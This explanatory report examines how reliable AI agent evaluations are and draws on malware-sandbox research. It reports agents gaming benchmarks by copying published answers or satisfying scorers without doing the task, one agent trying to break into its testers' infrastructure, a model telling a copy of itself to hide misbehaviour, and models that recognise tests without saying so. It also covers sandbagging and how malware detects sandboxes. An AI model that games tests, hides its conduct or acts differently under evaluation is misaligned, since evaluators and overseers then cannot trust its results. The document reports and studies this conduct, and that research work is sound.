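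The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts more emphasis on reading transcripts. It uses AI models to search them for suspicious behaviour and people to check what the models find. CAISI notes that this review can also expose faulty tools or tasks. According to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), consistent practices in this field are only beginning to emerge.

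Testers can also compare their scores with the developer's. If theirs are much lower, the cause may be how they are running the model, since a compressed copy or a wrong setting can weaken it without causing an error message. A more demanding check is to have another team try to beat the result. METR suggests doing this to judge afterwards whether the original testers were right to say that they knew of no easy improvement. If the second team failed, that would support their claim, although both teams might have missed the same technique.

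### Broken and impossible tasks

Some failures are the testers' fault. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading transcripts of tasks on which the commercial products had done surprisingly badly, and rescored the runs. METR might have missed the problem if it had affected every scaffold equally.

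*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) describes a worse case. AISI had misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak. If the scoring had recorded only success or failure, this run would have counted as evidence that the model lacked a skill, although the task couldn't test for that skill.

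An impossible task is hard to recognise from the scores, because AI models can also fail a very difficult task on every attempt. The best evidence that a task is possible is that a person has done it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For some tasks, however, it has no reliable measurement of how long people take and has to estimate.

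Changing the tasks can change the results considerably. When METR (2026) tested the same models with a larger set of tasks and new testing infrastructure in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

### Answers found online and scorers fooled

Cheating can push a score above the model's real ability. AISI uses "cheating" to mean any action outside a task's scope or rules that takes a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Intent doesn't affect the measurement, because a copied answer is no evidence of skill even if no rule forbade copying.

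In December 2025 CAISI published a search of its own past tests. One of them was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Former contestants have posted solutions to many of the puzzles online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a published answer, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It also found that agents had got one answer from a configuration file, where somebody had included it by accident.

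CAISI also checked SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks based on bugs that programmers had already fixed in real software. In two of 498 tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the program and used it to write its fix, which would have raised its score by 0.4 percentage points. NIST cites a much larger effect found by Scale AI, a testing company. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many test sets, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Part of that drop could be due to losing legitimate help from the site.

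An agent can also satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the task. In CVE-Bench, the agent had to use a known security flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, but the scorer checked only for the effect. CAISI found that five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, produced the effect on some tasks without using the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five tasks with changes that would not have repaired the software.

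CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, although attempts were much more common. AISI measured attempts in its cyber tests of five models, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the rates from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. AISI regards these figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Many attempts fail, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, so the rates don't measure how much cheating inflated the scores.

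Asking the model is not a reliable alternative to that review. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. Testers therefore need to record what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

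Unclear instructions caused some of the trouble. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up published Cybench solutions, and its CVE-Bench rules seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, which CAISI considered legitimate. It has since rewritten the rules. It now runs programming tests offline and lets agents in cyber tests install software but visit only approved websites. These changes should make scores easier to interpret, but the limits on internet access could deprive an agent of information that a real attacker would have.

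### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a result. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time. It describes the task's difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

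METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, b determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction comes to one half whatever the value of b.

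METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated how the results would change if it treated them differently.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
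|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose an agent makes six runs at a task that takes an expert 20 hours. It solves the task honestly in two, fails in one and cheats in three. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers drop those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. The first figure suggests a horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest a horizon above it. When a test has few long tasks, a few such scoring decisions can shift the whole curve.

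None of the three ways to treat runs in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping them would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheated more when it was stuck, the remaining runs would make it look too capable.

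METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. The estimates depended heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it treated them. Dropping those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Two of the estimates are well above that limit, and the confidence interval of the lowest one extends above it.

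The model looks ordinary or extraordinary depending on the choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR nevertheless judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's figures, and the model might depart from the trend.

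The cheating rate also depends on the test, so it measures the model together with a particular set of tasks and instructions. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence the rate. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.4.

### Failing on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A developer could train a model to fail particular tests while keeping most of its ability. A model might also deliberately underperform without such training, for instance because it detects that it is being tested. Deliberate failure is harder to spot than cheating, because a plausible wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one.

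Testers can check whether their methods would uncover a hidden ability. METR suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers can use the password to see what the model can do, but the testers don't have it. If the testers report that the model lacks the ability, their negative results on other models deserve less trust. *The Elicitation Game* uses this approach to compare several elicitation techniques. A technique that passes may still miss an ability hidden in some other way.

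METR has also collected examples of the behaviour in MALT, a dataset from October 2025. According to METR's description, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it contains hand-reviewed transcripts of conduct that threatens the integrity of tests, including sandbagging. Some of the examples occurred naturally, and others came from models prompted to behave that way. The dataset is useful for testing detectors, but not for estimating how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

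OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it mildly reassuring that this conduct was open enough for OpenAI to catch, but said it could become more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately failed a capability test, but they make it harder to assume that a model's failures are never deliberate.

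### Why runs must be independent

Even when every success and failure is genuine, testers can overestimate how much they have learned if their runs are not independent. If one of ten agents crashes a server they all share, the other nine fail for the same reason, and the testers have something closer to one observation than ten. Agents can also pass information between runs that the testers believe are separate, as some did in an OpenAI test in July 2026.

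Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Suppose a group contains m runs, the outcome of each has variance v, and any two outcomes have correlation r. The variance of their sum is mv + m(m − 1)rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the runs were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v/m. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. The group carries as much information as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] independent runs.

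For ten runs with r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so they are worth about 2.7 independent runs. Adding runs to the same group helps very little, because the group can never be worth more than 1/r independent runs, or about 3.3 here.

Suppose a team makes 100 runs in ten such groups, and the agent succeeds in 50 of the runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But the 100 runs give only as much information as 27 independent runs, so the correct margin is about 19 points. A team that puts all its runs in one group can't detect this problem, because it has no other group to compare.

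Runs of the same task can be correlated even if each starts on a clean machine. If GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails a third and solves the rest half the time, the correlation between runs of one task is about 0.67. Testers then learn about as much about other tasks of similar length from six runs of one task as they would from single runs of 1.4 different tasks. To learn how the agent does on such tasks in general, the team should add more tasks, though repeated runs are still the right way to learn how reliably it solves a particular task.

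The right margin of error depends on what the testers want to know. In NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report on AI models in general, CAISI distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on similar questions outside it. For the benchmark questions alone, a simple average produced much wider confidence intervals than a method suited to that purpose. Testers who choose the wrong calculation can therefore understate their precision as well as overstate it.

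## Does the software behave differently when it is being tested?

An AI model can fail a test on purpose only if it recognises that it is being tested. Malware that hides from researchers must also recognise when it is being tested, and researchers have studied such malware for longer. Malware is also the simpler case, because its author decides which signs of a laboratory to look for and writes the check into the program. Nobody writes such a check into an AI model, but the model may have learned in training what tests look like.

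### One sample on several machines

A laboratory machine can differ from an ordinary one in its hardware, speed, installed programs, network connection and traces of past use. Malware that detects such a difference may exit, crash or do something harmless. Hiding every difference is impractical, so some researchers look instead for samples that behave differently on different machines.

The obvious method, running a sample on two machines and comparing the results, can mislead because a sample can behave differently even on two runs on the same machine. It may have chosen a random file name, for example, or a server may have replied late. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues avoided this problem by recording everything that the operating system passed to a sample on a reference machine, then feeding the same inputs to the sample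 in their sandbox. Any remaining difference in behaviour should have come from the sandbox.

The researchers tried this on ten samples known to contain no checks for a virtual machine. All ten behaved the same on both machines when given the recorded inputs, but only five did without them, so a simple comparison would have wrongly flagged the other five. The researchers also added six different checks, one at a time, to the source code of a known bot, and the method detected all six. This is their cleanest evidence, because nothing else about the bot had changed.

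In another trial, the method flagged all ten samples wrapped in protective software that either detects the sandbox's emulator or fails to work on it. A flag couldn't show which had happened. Both machines in these trials were virtual, so a sample that recognised both might have behaved the same way on each and gone unflagged. *MalGene* (Kirat and Vigna, 2015) describes comparisons that include a physical machine, which solves that problem.

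Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), accepted that runs vary and measured how much. They ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes and recorded its network activity and lasting changes to the system. The distance between two runs was

1 − (number of actions in both runs ÷ number of actions in either run).

For each pair of sandboxes, the researchers took the largest distance between a run in one and a run in the other, and subtracted the largest distance between two runs in the same sandbox. A sample's score was the highest result for any pair. Suppose a sample's runs differ by up to 0.7 between sandboxes. If they differ by up to 0.1 within a sandbox, the score is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.4. If they differ by up to 0.5 within a sandbox, the score is 0.2, and the difference between sandboxes may just be the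 sample's usual variation from run to run.

Of 1,686 samples, 431 (25.6%) scored above the threshold. If the researchers had counted any lasting difference between runs, they would have flagged 58.7%. About a quarter of the samples showed such a difference even between runs in the same sandbox.

A sample can behave differently in a sandbox without detecting it. Among 185 samples the researchers classified by hand, 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Of these, 23 evaded one of the two monitoring systems, and the other 20 depended on the machine's software, language or settings. Both problems spoil a recording, but researchers can fix the second by installing what the sample needs.

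The method also misses some evasion. All four sandboxes had similar network connections, so a sample that detected the laboratory's connection would have stayed inactive in every one and scored zero. Some variants of the spam bot Cutwail, for example, could detect when researchers had redirected the bot's mail.

### Signs of wear

Even a physical computer with no visible monitoring can look suspicious if nobody has ever used it. Sandbox operators usually restore a machine to the same clean state after each run, so it never builds up the clutter of an ordinary PC.

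Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017), in *Spotless Sandboxes*, collected traces of use from 270 people's computers, 98 sandbox machines from 16 services, and 22 fresh installations of Windows. To protect privacy, they recorded totals, not the contents of files. They trained a simple classifier on part of the data to tell sandboxes from users' computers, then tested it on 49 of each that were not in the training data. It misclassified two sandboxes and five users' computers, for an accuracy of 92.86%.

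That figure may be too high for an unfamiliar sandbox. The researchers split the sandbox machines at random, and 50 of the 98 belonged to a single search engine, so its machines almost certainly ended up in both the training and test data, as happens with malware families in a random split. The study shows that a program could tell a sandbox from a used computer, but not how much malware in circulation does so.

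### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Three claims about AI models are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that a model can tell a test from real use, that it states in its output that it is being tested, and that it acts differently because it has detected a test.

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked questions such as whether somebody wanted to get a task done or to measure the model. For each model, they used up to five questions that had worked best on a separate part of the data, because questions that suited one model could work badly on another.

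They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Asking the question may also make the model more likely to say that a transcript comes from a test. AUROC is unaffected if this shifts the model's judgment of every transcript equally, because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, but it can change if ambiguous transcripts are affected more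 than clear ones.

The transcripts caused another problem, because real conversations contain replies from whichever model the user was talking to. That model's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores for real use, and every model that Li and colleagues asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A careless choice of transcripts could therefore make a model seem good at recognising tests when it is partly responding to another model's style.

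Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to ask it whether it thinks it is being tested. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes could separate tests from real use in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly classified existing safety tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish tests from real use in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

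But many tests have a recognisable layout, such as a question with lettered answers, that real conversations rarely have. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes an experiment that partly separated the effect of layout from that of purpose. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard benchmark formats and did not generalise to free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues took the sensible precaution of building their probes from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an evaluator. But their final comparison was between a benchmark and ordinary chats, so layout may still have helped the probes tell the two apart.

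### Does the model say so?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers search it for remarks about being in a test. The rate of such remarks can change greatly while a model is still in training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, taken from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. The tests differed, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

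Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that more recent system cards have given lower rates for newer models. They warn against reading this as a fall in awareness, and AISI's figures for two Claude models support their warning.

| Model | Identified tests when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
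| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A tester who looked only at unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests. The gap shows that a model can make fewer unprompted remarks about being tested even as its ability to recognise tests improves. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 had recognised the tests without saying so, because the question may have prompted it to consider a possibility it had not considered during the task. The 2026 overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a harder case, in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as though it knew it was in a test but its reasoning showed no sign of this.

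Heidari and colleagues compared, prompt by prompt, the awareness of being tested that models stated in their responses with the awareness that probes detected, and found almost no relation. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses stated no such awareness, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. The probes may also have been measuring something other than this awareness.

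To try to settle what probes measure, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. This gave them a known answer to check the probes against. They then tried ten probes and two other families of methods for reading internal states, without giving any of them information about what the sign meant. No method reliably recovered its meaning. The model was artificial and relied on conspicuous cues, so a natural case might well be harder.

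Testers often can't read a model's full reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) checked only some of its models for stated awareness of being tested, because the reasoning of many others was available only in summary or not at all.

Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was reasonable, but if evaluators withhold a verdict only when a model mentions the test, a model that recognises tests just as often without mentioning them will get a clean assessment.

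### Does it act differently?

If a model mentions a test and then behaves well, an implausible scenario could have caused both the remark and the good behaviour. Researchers can only tell whether awareness of the test caused the good behaviour by changing that awareness and keeping the task the same.

One way to test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour is to edit its written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that did this and got different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open models. These results are compatible if awareness matters more when a model has something to conceal. Neither study can show what happens when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention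 it in its reasoning, because there are no remarks to edit.

Another way is steering, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity associated with tests and strengthen or weaken it while the model works. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The paper also cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in which the effects of steering varied in size and direction from one model to another. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

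Most of this evidence concerns good and bad behaviour, not ability. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on capability tests. It used prompts to induce models to underperform, then replaced the reasoning about evaluation with ordinary reasoning. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples, the model had explicitly reasoned about the evaluation, and the replacement restored the correct performance. Awareness of being tested can therefore lower a capability score. But the prompts were meant to cause underperformance, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary tests.

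A model that recognises tests more accurately is not necessarily more likely to act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently when tested, but it doesn't show that the model does.

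### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of the answers classified the sessions as tests. The AUROC scores don't reflect this kind of error. A model that rates every real session as fairly test-like and every test as more so gets a perfect score, even if it calls all of them tests.

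Real tasks greatly outnumber tests, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's tasks is a test, and the agent recognises 90% of tests but also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. In a thousand tasks, it would suspect a test about 101 times and be wrong about 100 of them. If it took more risks whenever it suspected a test, nearly all of those risks would involve real systems.

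Testers can cause the same mistake by telling a model that everything it encounters is simulated. When Donnelly and colleagues told a model they had trained that it was in an evaluation, the share of real conversations in which it signalled that it was being tested rose from 14.8% to 62.1%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share rose from 5% to 94.3%. But the share stayed below 7% on both agent tests in the study, so the statement may matter less when an agent is working on a long task.

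Whether telling an agent that a network is simulated damages validity depends on what testers want to know. If they want to know whether the agent can break in, the statement may stop it from refusing, and a criminal could tell it the same thing. But in a test of whether the agent would break in without authorisation, the statement removes the circumstance they are trying to study. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

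Telling an agent that its targets are fake becomes dangerous if the agent can reach anything outside the test. An agent that finds a real company's server has already been told that the server is fake, and it may take realistic details as a sign that the test is well made. In 2026, models attacked real organisations that they took for simulated ones. It would be safer for testers to list the machines the agent may attack and tell it to treat everything else as real, but containment shouldn't depend on the agent believing them.

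### Do the remedies work?

The oldest remedy is to make the test environment more realistic. For malware, this takes more than adding a few fake documents. Miramirkhani and colleagues repeatedly removed the most useful sign of wear from their data and retrained their classifier for detecting sandboxes. It was still more than 90% accurate after they removed 20 signs. The signs also have to be consistent with each other, since a machine that is supposed to be old but has very little clutter looks odd. They therefore built statistical models of how traces accumulate with age, which sandbox operators can use to give a machine a consistent history. They didn't test whether malware becomes more active on a machine aged in this way.

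Many businesses now do ordinary work on virtual machines, so malware that avoids every virtual machine loses potential victims. Miramirkhani and colleagues report that the number of samples relying on checks for virtual machines had begun to fall by 2017.

For AI models, the task has to be realistic as well as the machine. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two tests built on practical work, one in programming and one covering a range of occupations. The model almost never identified the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive for the work, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked where they came from. A task can look like useful work and still be recognisable as part of a benchmark.

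Testers can avoid inventing tasks by starting from real usage. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The user's request is genuine, but the earlier replies usually come from a different model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and found that the original model's identity still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in their scores, with no steady decline as more messages were replaced. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one under test. The method is a good way to test ordinary conduct but is less suited to testing dangerous abilities. Few users ask an agent to break into a company, and testers can't let it carry out the request on the real company's network.

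Steering could in principle remove a model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. In the best demonstration, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then steered it so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the model and knew how it behaved with real users. Testers don't know this about an ordinary model, and the results of Donnelly and colleagues suggest that they can't yet rely on a probe to confirm that the awareness is gone.

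Steering may also change more than awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that steering alters how readily models comply with harmful requests. The model could have been refusing more because it recognized the test, or steering could have weakened its refusals directly. In a capability test, strong steering can damage the ability being measured. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some settings. As with fine-tuning, outside testers may lack the necessary access.

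Testers who can't stop an agent from recognising a test can still estimate how that recognition affects its behaviour, with the design that Lindorfer and colleagues used for malware. They could run two versions of the same task many times each, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If results differ more between versions than between runs of the same version, the signs probably affect the score. If they don't, the agent may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests, just as malware that detects every sandbox appears to behave consistently.

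## Do results from a test environment hold in the real world?

Malware can behave differently in a sandbox without detecting it. Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, tries to insert its code into particular programs on the victim's computer. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran Blackmoon samples for *Does Every Second Count?*, but none of those programs was running, so the samples soon exited. The recordings were accurate, but a researcher who concluded from them that Blackmoon does very little would be wrong about any computer that runs the targeted programs.

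Every experiment covers a limited time, a few machines and a simplified network. Malware researchers have measured how much some of these limits affect results. There is much less such evidence for AI agents, so testers mostly have to reason from known differences between test networks and real ones.

### How long to run a sample

Malware papers rarely explain their choice of how long to run each sample, and Küchler and colleagues found times ranging from 30 seconds to an hour. To learn how long security companies run samples, they wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds. They submitted it to VirusTotal and other public services, and over the next month 32 sandboxes ran it, typically for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

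The researchers then measured what such short runs miss. Between November 2019 and May 2020 they collected about 86,000 malicious samples and 14,000 harmless programs. They ran each malicious sample on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal. Each program ran for up to 15 minutes on a Windows 7 machine with an Internet connection and some simulated user activity. They excluded about a tenth of the malicious samples because these did too little to count as working. Of the remaining malware, over half finished within a minute and 81% within ten minutes.

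They judged how much new behaviour appeared over time by recording which blocks of a program's code had run. Their measure was

relative coverage at time t = blocks that had run by time t ÷ blocks that ran in the full 15 minutes.

Across all the samples, relative coverage reached about 98% after two minutes. Even among samples still running at the end, it passed 90% in the first minute. These samples kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly repeated themselves, as ransomware does when it encrypts one file after another. A detector trained on the first two minutes of activity did as well as one trained on the first ten, with an AUROC of 0.967 against 0.966. The training and test data covered the same families, so the scores don't measure how well either detector would do on new families.

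Küchler and colleagues recommend running a sample for two minutes, which is usually enough to sort malware from harmless programs. But the 98% is a share of what a sample did in 15 minutes on one machine, and a single run typically exposed only 10% to 40% of the program's code. If 220 of a program's 1,000 blocks run in 15 minutes, a two-minute run would record about 216 of them. Neither run would reveal the other 780. Some of those may only handle rare errors, but others may run only in response to a command, a date or a particular program. A longer run on the same machine won't reveal them unless the right condition occurs.

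A test environment may lack a person to respond to the program. About a fifth of the malicious samples that ran for the full 15 minutes used a graphical interface to show messages to the user and get a response. Simulated mouse activity helps only if it includes the click the program needs.

Two minutes is also too short for some studies of network traffic. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier work in which Rossow and colleagues ran malware samples for up to an hour. In the first five minutes, Rossow's group saw 95% of the network protocols the malware used, but only 23.6% of the remote machines it contacted. A short run could therefore show what kind of traffic a bot produces, but a blocklist based on it would miss most of the addresses.

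### The same malware on different computers

A sandbox can also mislead because it is only one computer. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) argues that malware's behaviour depends on a mixture of factors that researchers may only see by monitoring many real machines. The study used records of 7.6 million executions on 5.4 million Windows computers, which an antivirus company had collected in 2018 from customers who agreed to share them.

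The customers had started the programs themselves, when the company didn't yet know which ones were harmful, so the researchers didn't release any malware. A year later, Avllazagaj and colleagues used results from VirusTotal to identify 2,424 malware samples, 1,621 unwanted programs and 22,443 harmless ones. Each had run on at least ten computers.

They counted the actions in each execution, such as creating a file or changing a system setting. For each sample, they compared executions on different computers within a week and took the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A few unusual executions, such as one that stopped when somebody switched the computer off, have little effect on this range. The median gap was 59 actions for malware, 19 for unwanted programs and 8 for harmless ones. For half the malware samples, each execution in the busiest quarter therefore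 had at least 59 more actions than any in the quietest quarter. The average execution in the whole dataset had about 150 actions.

The operating system explained some of the variation. The Ramnit worm used an attack to gain extra privileges, but only on a vulnerable version of Windows 7 and only if it didn't already have administrator rights. The attack created many mutexes, markers that programs use to coordinate their work. Many sandboxes ran Windows 7, so a researcher could easily have built a detection rule around these markers that failed on most other machines.

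Names varied even more than counts. For the typical malware sample, no complete file name or system setting appeared in every execution. Fragments of names were more useful. File-name fragments from one computer matched, on average, 82% of a sample's executions on other computers, and those from three computers matched about 90%. For file paths, the benefit of adding computers levelled off at about seven.

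The variation affected the grouping of malware by behaviour as well as detection rules. When the researchers repeated a well-known grouping method, a third of the samples had runs in more than one group. Running each sample only once would have hidden the problem, because each sample would have appeared in only one group.

Avllazagaj and colleagues recommend running each sample on at least three differently configured virtual machines, and again about three weeks later. They learned more from comparing machines than from comparing days. Their figures come from computers with different owners, software and histories, so three copies of the same sandbox would add very little. They suggest generating the machines at random and giving them realistic signs of use.

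The study measures how much victims' computers differ from one another, which is not quite the same as the difference between a sandbox and a victim's computer. It covers only malware that the antivirus scanner had missed and that ran normally to the end, and it excludes network traffic and polymorphic files that appeared on only one computer, so the 59 actions are not an estimate for all malware. The finding that a single machine is a poor sample of victims is much more reliable, because the programs ran on ordinary people's computers and evasion of research sandboxes can explain little of the variation.

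### Servers that have gone

Running the same malware sample later can produce a different result because the criminals' servers have changed. One sample that Avllazagaj and colleagues examined, a version of Kuaizip, kept running after the second week of April 2018 but stopped downloading the programs it had fetched before. A researcher who first ran it in May would have missed those downloads. Küchler and colleagues avoided much of this problem by running each sample on the day it appeared. They expect older samples would have stopped sooner.

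Even a fresh sample may reach the laboratory late in a criminal campaign. In *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication*, Lever, Kotzias and colleagues (2017) examined the network traffic of 26.8 million samples collected over five years. They found more than 300,000 malware domains that had been active for at least two weeks before anyone analysed the corresponding samples. Criminals might use a domain heavily in that time and then abandon it, in which case a sandbox would record only the end of its activity, or none.

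If the criminals' server has gone, researchers can sometimes build a substitute. They have to work out what messages the malware expects, and the results of the experiment then depend on how closely the substitute imitates the original.

### A botnet in the laboratory

Calvet, Davis and colleagues (2010), in *The case for in-the-lab botnet experimentation*, built a laboratory version of an entire botnet, Waledac. It had 2,300 machines that sent spam and 500 relays that passed messages between them and the command-and-control server. They ran the criminals' own program on virtual machines, about 30 on each physical machine, with no connection to any outside network. They wrote the server software themselves, using what they had learned from watching the real botnet.

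Researchers tested a way of shutting down the Waledac botnet by filling the bots' contact lists with fake machines. With no interference, the botnet sent about 13,200 messages a minute. The attack worked, and spam fell drastically in less than an hour. Unexpectedly, after an initial drop, output recovered and rose well above its normal level before collapsing.

For a while, the botnet under attack sent more spam than a healthy one. Calvet and colleagues traced this to the server, which had been overloaded with bots. As the fake machines captured some of them, the server had more capacity for the rest, which then got new spam orders whenever they requested them. The researchers also found that attacking 25 relays led to the botnet's final collapse sooner than attacking 100 or 200. Running one bot in a sandbox could not have revealed either effect.

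The laboratory botnet also changed the researchers' view of an apparent mistake by the criminals. The real server had used the same encryption key for every bot for about ten months. When they tried to give each laboratory bot its own key, the extra computation overloaded their server. The researchers concluded that the criminals had probably shared the key deliberately.

Even at this scale, not every part of the experiment was realistic. The surge in spam depended on the capacity of a server the researchers had supplied, which had four processors and eight gigabytes of memory. They thought the real botnet would behave similarly, but acknowledged that a stronger server would probably have reduced the effect. The experiment shows that a partial takedown can temporarily increase spam, but not how much the real Waledac's output would have risen.

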